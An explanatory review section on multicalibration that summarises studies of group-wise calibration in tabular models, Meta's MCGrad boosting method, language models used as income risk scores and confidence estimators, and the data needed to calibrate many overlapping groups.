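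### Nine datasets and a choice of corrections

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, trained more than 1,000 models on five tabular datasets and ran correction algorithms on them over 40,000 times. The datasets range from 11,079 to 195,665 records and cover Californian incomes, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, credit card defaults in Taiwan, mortgage applications in Texas, and American households' medical visits (MEPS). For each dataset, the researchers defined roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups by traits such as race, age and education, or by pairs of traits, as in "Black women". Every group made up at least 0.5% of its dataset.

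Hansen and colleagues' main measure is worst-group calibration error, the largest expected calibration error among the groups. A group's expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between predictions and outcome rates, across all levels of prediction. The team used a version that smooths over nearby predictions, because sorting people into fixed ranges can give different answers for different ranges.

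They then compared uncorrected models with two kinds of correction. Isotonic regression applies one curve to everyone's predictions. Multicalibration algorithms, including the one by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, correct predictions within the listed groups. The researchers tried many settings of each algorithm and picked the best on separate validation data, so any benefit from group correction had a good chance of showing up.

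For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, it rarely did. On the income, marketing and credit data, it lowered worst-group error by 0.01 at most. On the mortgage data, where the models were less well calibrated to begin with, it lowered the error by 0.03 to 0.07. A second set of groups gave much the same picture. These are the results on MEPS, where the task is to predict whether a household makes at least ten medical visits:

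| Worst-group error / share correct | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 / 86.4% | 0.089 / 86.4% | 0.104 / 83.5% |
| Random forest | 0.083 / 86.3% | 0.084 / 86.2% | 0.104 / 83.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 / 86.6% | 0.097 / 86.3% | 0.104 / 83.5% |
| Decision tree | 0.166 / 85.0% | 0.186 / 83.8% | 0.104 / 83.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 / 85.7% | 0.218 / 84.7% | 0.104 / 83.5% |
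| Naive Bayes | 0.287 / 71.4% | 0.122 / 83.1% | 0.104 / 83.5% |

Part of the error of 0.08 in the worst group is noise. The smallest MEPS group has 704 members. If a fifth of them were in the test set, chance alone would typically move their outcome rate by 0.03, and calibration error adds up such chance gaps at every level of prediction.

Naive Bayes appears to gain most, but on this dataset the algorithm seems to have replaced the model more than it corrected it. Naive Bayes treats features as independent pieces of evidence, so related features push its predictions too close to 0 or 1. Correction cut its worst-group error by almost two thirds and raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points. However, the last column of the table is the same for all six models. The most likely explanation is that the search, which could reserve up to 100% of the training data for correction, reserved all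 of it. The original model would then have learned nothing, and the final predictions would depend only on the groups. Their accuracy is 83.5%, barely better than the roughly 83.1% achieved by predicting "fewer than ten visits" for everyone.

Isotonic regression did almost as well for naive Bayes, with no settings to tune. It is less dependable for groups because it fits a single correction to everyone. For the decision tree, it cut overall calibration error from 0.047 to 0.015, while the worst group's error stayed about the same or rose slightly.

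Correction can also reduce accuracy, because records reserved for it are not available for training. For neural networks on the mortgage data, worst-group calibration error was lowest with 40% of the training data held back, while accuracy was highest with 10%. Choosing the better-calibrated version lowered accuracy by about 2%. Correcting with the same records that trained the model avoids this loss, but in most cases it either failed to improve calibration or made it clearly worse.

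On image and text data, however, the Hébert-Johnson algorithm lowered worst-group error in five of six tests. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that detects tumours in tissue images. For one that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or not, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, but accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 84.8%. For a small language model that flags toxic comments, the algorithm lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it more, to 0.032.

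The theorem that large networks become multicalibrated assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't conflict with the better results of the small networks on tabular data. A large network can fit a limited training set so closely that it becomes overconfident about new cases. Isotonic regression lowered worst-group error in four of the six tests, so much of the error was probably overconfidence that all groups shared.

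### Why the simulated forest did worse than the real ones

In Ye and Li's simulation, a random forest could keep a large subgroup bias. On MEPS, the forest and logistic regression had the same worst-group error and almost equal accuracy.

Some of the difference is a matter of scale. The simulated outcome has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so a bias of 0.2 is about 8% of a standard deviation. For a yes/no outcome with a base rate of 0.41, as in the Californian income data, 8% of a standard deviation is about four percentage points. An error of that size could easily go unnoticed in a small MEPS group, but hardly among the 92,354 women in the income data, where correction lowered worst-group error by no more than 0.01.

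So the forests on the income data really were better calibrated, probably because of how the groups differ. In the simulation, group membership shifts the outcome considerably, and no other feature is related to group membership. In the income data, men and women differ in occupation and working hours, which accounts for part of the gap in pay. A forest that splits on occupation and hours captures that part even in trees that never split on sex. This agrees with the small miscalibration by race that Pfohl and colleagues found in census data when they withheld race from the model.

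Real data can still contain groups like the simulated ones, and testing 20 groups defined by one or two traits leaves most possible groups unchecked.

### How MCGrad finds groups

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a correction method that Meta runs on hundreds of models. They found that many engineers struggled to say which groups a model should be calibrated for. With MCGrad, engineers name only the features that matter, such as age and country, and the method looks for groups within them:

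1. Add the finished model's prediction to the list of features.
2. Train boosted trees on these features to reduce the log loss, which for each case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. Add the trees' output to the prediction on the log-odds scale, and rescale the result slightly.
4. Repeat with the new prediction as the extra feature, and stop when the loss on held-out data no longer falls.

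Because the prediction is also a feature, a tree can select people by both group and prediction, such as the members of B whose prediction is 0.18 in the two-group example.

One pass may not be enough, since changing the predictions moves people into new ranges where other errors can appear. On the largest public datasets, MCGrad used 20 or more rounds. Haimovich and colleagues later proved that if each round's fit is close to optimal, the smallest multicalibration error reached on the training data within $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

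If the first round raises the loss on the held-out data, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged. It is fast because it doesn't go through a list of groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm.

### A disagreement over isotonic regression

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting each time from a logistic regression. They measured the statistical evidence of miscalibration in each group by dividing the group's calibration error by the amount that chance would typically produce, then took the highest value across all groups. Over a very large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced this value by an average of 56%, isotonic regression by 10% and the Hébert-Johnson algorithm by 1%. On the short lists of groups from Hansen and colleagues' study, the reductions were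 54%, 16% and 36%, respectively.

Tax and colleagues say that this contradicts two of the earlier findings, that isotonic regression is often competitive and that group correction may reduce accuracy. However, the two studies use different measures. Statistical evidence of an error grows with the size of the group, so an error of 0.01 is about 22 times the chance level in a group of a million but below it in a group of 1,000. MCGrad cut the measure by 93% on the largest public dataset, which had 3.2 million records, but by only 4% and 3% on the credit and MEPS data, which both studies used. The two studies therefore agree that there is little to gain on small datasets.

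MCGrad also lowered log loss by an average of 10%, but that is weak evidence about calibration within groups. Boosted trees often predict better than logistic regression. On one of the census tasks, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) reports a Brier score of 0.18 for logistic regression and 0.13 for boosted trees. Adding trees to a logistic regression would therefore improve it even if calibration were not a goal.

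### Results from Meta's deployed models

The tests on Meta's own models partly avoid this problem. On one platform, engineers compared MCGrad with the existing versions of 27 models in live experiments. All 27 were already boosted trees calibrated with Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to everyone's predictions. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, and Meta switched those to the MCGrad version.

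On another platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated models with and without MCGrad in two separate periods:

| | 120 models | 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 89% | 80% |
| Models with lower calibration error | 86% | 86% |
| Models with higher AUC | 80% | 79% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in calibration error | −54% | −58% |
| Change in calibration error, 90th percentile | +8% | +26% |

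Calibration error typically halved while log loss fell by about 1%, so a developer who looked only at log loss could have missed most of the problem. Tax and colleagues report calibration only for all users together, not for particular groups. The models on this platform had not been recalibrated before, so a single recalibration curve for everyone might have produced part of the gain.

The AUC results are more informative about groups. Applying a single increasing curve to all predictions cannot change AUC, so a rise means that MCGrad changed how some people ranked relative to others, and that these changes improved the ranking on average. In about four out of five models, then, people with similar predictions probably had different outcome rates that the features could reveal. The median rise in AUC was small, at less than 0.2%. Some of the models may have had too few trees at the start,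 in which case any further training would have helped.

Correction made some models worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these and found that engineers had made errors in setting up the data for most of them, such as using training and test sets from clearly different populations. They acknowledge that the safeguard may also fail when the population changes after deployment.

### Language models as risk scores

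The calibration guarantees for ordinary training assume that a model learned from the population it makes predictions about. A language model asked for a risk estimate usually hasn't, so there is little reason to expect it to be calibrated for any group.

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models on American census survey data. In the main task, the model reads a short description of a person, including age, occupation, education, working hours, sex and race, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. The risk score is the probability the model gives to the answer "above", divided by the total probability it gives to the two possible answers. The test set had 160,000 people, of whom 37% earned more than $50,000.

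Eight of the models came both in a base version, trained only to predict text, and in an instruction-tuned version, with further training to follow requests. Each cell shows the base version first:

| | Share correct | AUC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38% → 62% | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70% → 69% | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
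| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% → 78% | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 68% → 76% | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.21 |
| Boosted trees, for comparison | 82% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Instruction tuning raised AUC in six of the eight pairs and lowered it in none, but it also increased calibration error in six. Llama 3 8B got far more answers right after tuning, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. The models' scores clustered around 0.5 before tuning, which was too cautious, and near 0 and 1 afterwards. Llama 3 70B's confidence went from 7 percentage points too low to 22 points too high.

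When Cruz and colleagues asked the tuned models to state a probability as a number, calibration improved for most of them, but AUC fell slightly. For GPT-4o mini, calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05 and AUC from 0.85 to 0.83.

They also compared results for Black, white and Asian people. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B had the largest gap. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, it scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people. For the tuned Yi 34B, the gap was 0.13. The other models had smaller gaps, and base models tended to give Black people scores that were too high relative to those of the other groups.

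Cruz and colleagues suggest that this reversal comes partly from the way tuning spreads out the scores. Suppose 30% of one group and 50% of another have high incomes. A model that pulls every estimate halfway towards 50% predicts 40% for the poorer group, which is 10 points too high, and 50% for the other group, which is right. A model that pushes estimates away from 50% might predict 20% for the poorer group, which is 10 points too low. Both biases can arise even when the model adjusts estimates in the same way for every race.

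One correction curve for everyone would remove the bias in both groups if that were the full explanation, but it would not close Mixtral's gap of 0.17, because that gap is between people whose actual chances are the same. Of all the features, race had the least influence on the models' ability to rank people, so the gap may have come largely through other features that differ by race.

Much stronger language models have replaced these since 2024, but a model can still rank cases well and be poorly calibrated. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) tests a medical language model on 3,329 women and 3,027 men. Its AUC was 0.92 for women and 0.90 for men, but its calibration error was 0.11 for women and 0.14 for men. Calibration error was 0.10 in the youngest age band and 0.17 in the oldest. These figures come from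 a sample in which about half the cases had the event. If the sampling favoured such cases, it could account for some of the error.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

Most measurements on language models concern a different prediction, the probability that the model's own answer is correct. The groups are kinds of questions instead of kinds of people. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. These errors can cancel out when averaged over all questions.

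Questions have no group labels, so Detommaso and colleagues created groups in two ways. They converted questions into numerical representations and clustered similar ones, and they had the language model answer yes/no questions about each prompt. They then applied a multicalibration algorithm to the confidence scores. In its usual form, the algorithm overfitted small cells, such as mathematics questions with a score of 0.7. They therefore corrected larger sets, such as all mathematics questions with a score up to 0.7. A predictor with no bias in any of a group's "up to" sets is also calibrated in that group. With this and other changes, the method improved both calibration and accuracy over existing ways of scoring confidence.

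Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such groups without a list of topics. Their method learns to place questions with similar errors close together, then averages the gap between correctness and confidence over each question's neighbours. A penalty stops it from isolating single questions, whose gaps are mostly due to chance. They first tried it on artificial data with three clusters. Among cases with a score of 0.5, the true probability was 0.27 in one cluster, 0.5 in another and 0.73 in the third, so the overall calibration plot looked almost perfect. The method's estimates of local error had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

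They then examined twelve language models on four benchmarks. For many combinations of model and benchmark, the model was overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, but for the rest the bias was much the same throughout. Where errors varied by region, correcting them locally worked better in the worst regions than isotonic regression or other methods that adjust the score alone. As with the feature-only predictor, such methods cannot separate two kinds of question that share a score. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models (2026)* extends the search to the model's written reasoning. A practitioner reads examples of this reasoning and writes diagnostic questions, and the answers define further groups.

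Limiting the error rate in every group can make a system less useful, because it answers fewer questions. Some systems decline to answer when their confidence falls below a threshold, which is set to keep the overall error rate within a chosen limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a slight change in the mix of groups made the standard method exceed its limit in up to 47% of trials. Their alternative keeps the error rate within the limit in every group, but the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower in the main tests.

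### The data cost of checking many groups

Calibration over everyone takes little data, since predicting the overall average outcome for every person is enough. Estimating an average to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, an error of 0.01 needs a million records instead of 10,000.

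The proof constructs a population in which the true rate rises in about $1/\varepsilon$ small steps. A modest collection of groups is enough to rule out any predictor that merges the steps. Each step then needs an estimate accurate to about $\varepsilon$, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records, so the steps together take about $1/\varepsilon^3$. This is a worst case, and real populations may need fewer records. The method that achieves $1/\varepsilon^3$ produces a randomised predictor, which may give different numbers to two people with identical features. The original algorithm produces a deterministic predictor, but its guarantee needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^7$ records.

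Adding more groups requires little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With ten yes/no traits, there are 59,048 groups that fix at least one trait and ignore the rest. Covering all of them takes about 3.7 times as much data as covering 20 groups. A short, fixed list of groups requires even less data. Five groups divide people into at most 32 cells, and a developer can predict the average outcome in each cell with on the order of $32/\varepsilon^2$ records. This method soon becomes impractical as the list grows, because twenty groups can create over a million cells.

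Small groups require the most data. The theorem multiplies each group's calibration error by the group's share of the population, so a guarantee of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1 in a group of 10% and doesn't limit the error at all in a group of 1%. Limiting the error to 0.1 in the smaller group requires $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which raises the worst-case number of records needed from a million to a billion. Checking only the average bias of one named group takes far less data, since a hundred members are enough to estimate it to within about 0.1.

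Intersecting groups quickly become small as more traits are combined. All ten traits together divide people into 1,024 combinations. If the 195,665 people in the income data were spread evenly, each combination would have 191 people, and chance would typically move its outcome rate by 3.6 percentage points. In MEPS, each combination would have 11 households, and the typical chance error would be 11 points. Hansen and colleagues' minimum group size of 0.5% is only 55 households in MEPS.

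For repeated boosting, Haimovich and colleagues guarantee a limit on multicalibration error on new data. This limit shrinks only with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. The guarantee also suggests running more rounds as the data grow, about twice as many when there are eight times as many records.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate group errors when few outcomes are known, using a sample of known cases and a separate sample of people with no recorded outcomes. In the two-group example, suppose a hospital knows that 34% of the population has a disease and that 100 of 340 confirmed cases belong to group B. Group B's cases then make up 0.34 × 100/340 = 10% of the population. Since B is 20% of the population, its disease rate must be 50%, which the hospital can compare with B's average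 prediction. The calculation requires the confirmed cases to be representative of all cases, so it would understate the rate in a group whose illnesses doctors diagnose less often.
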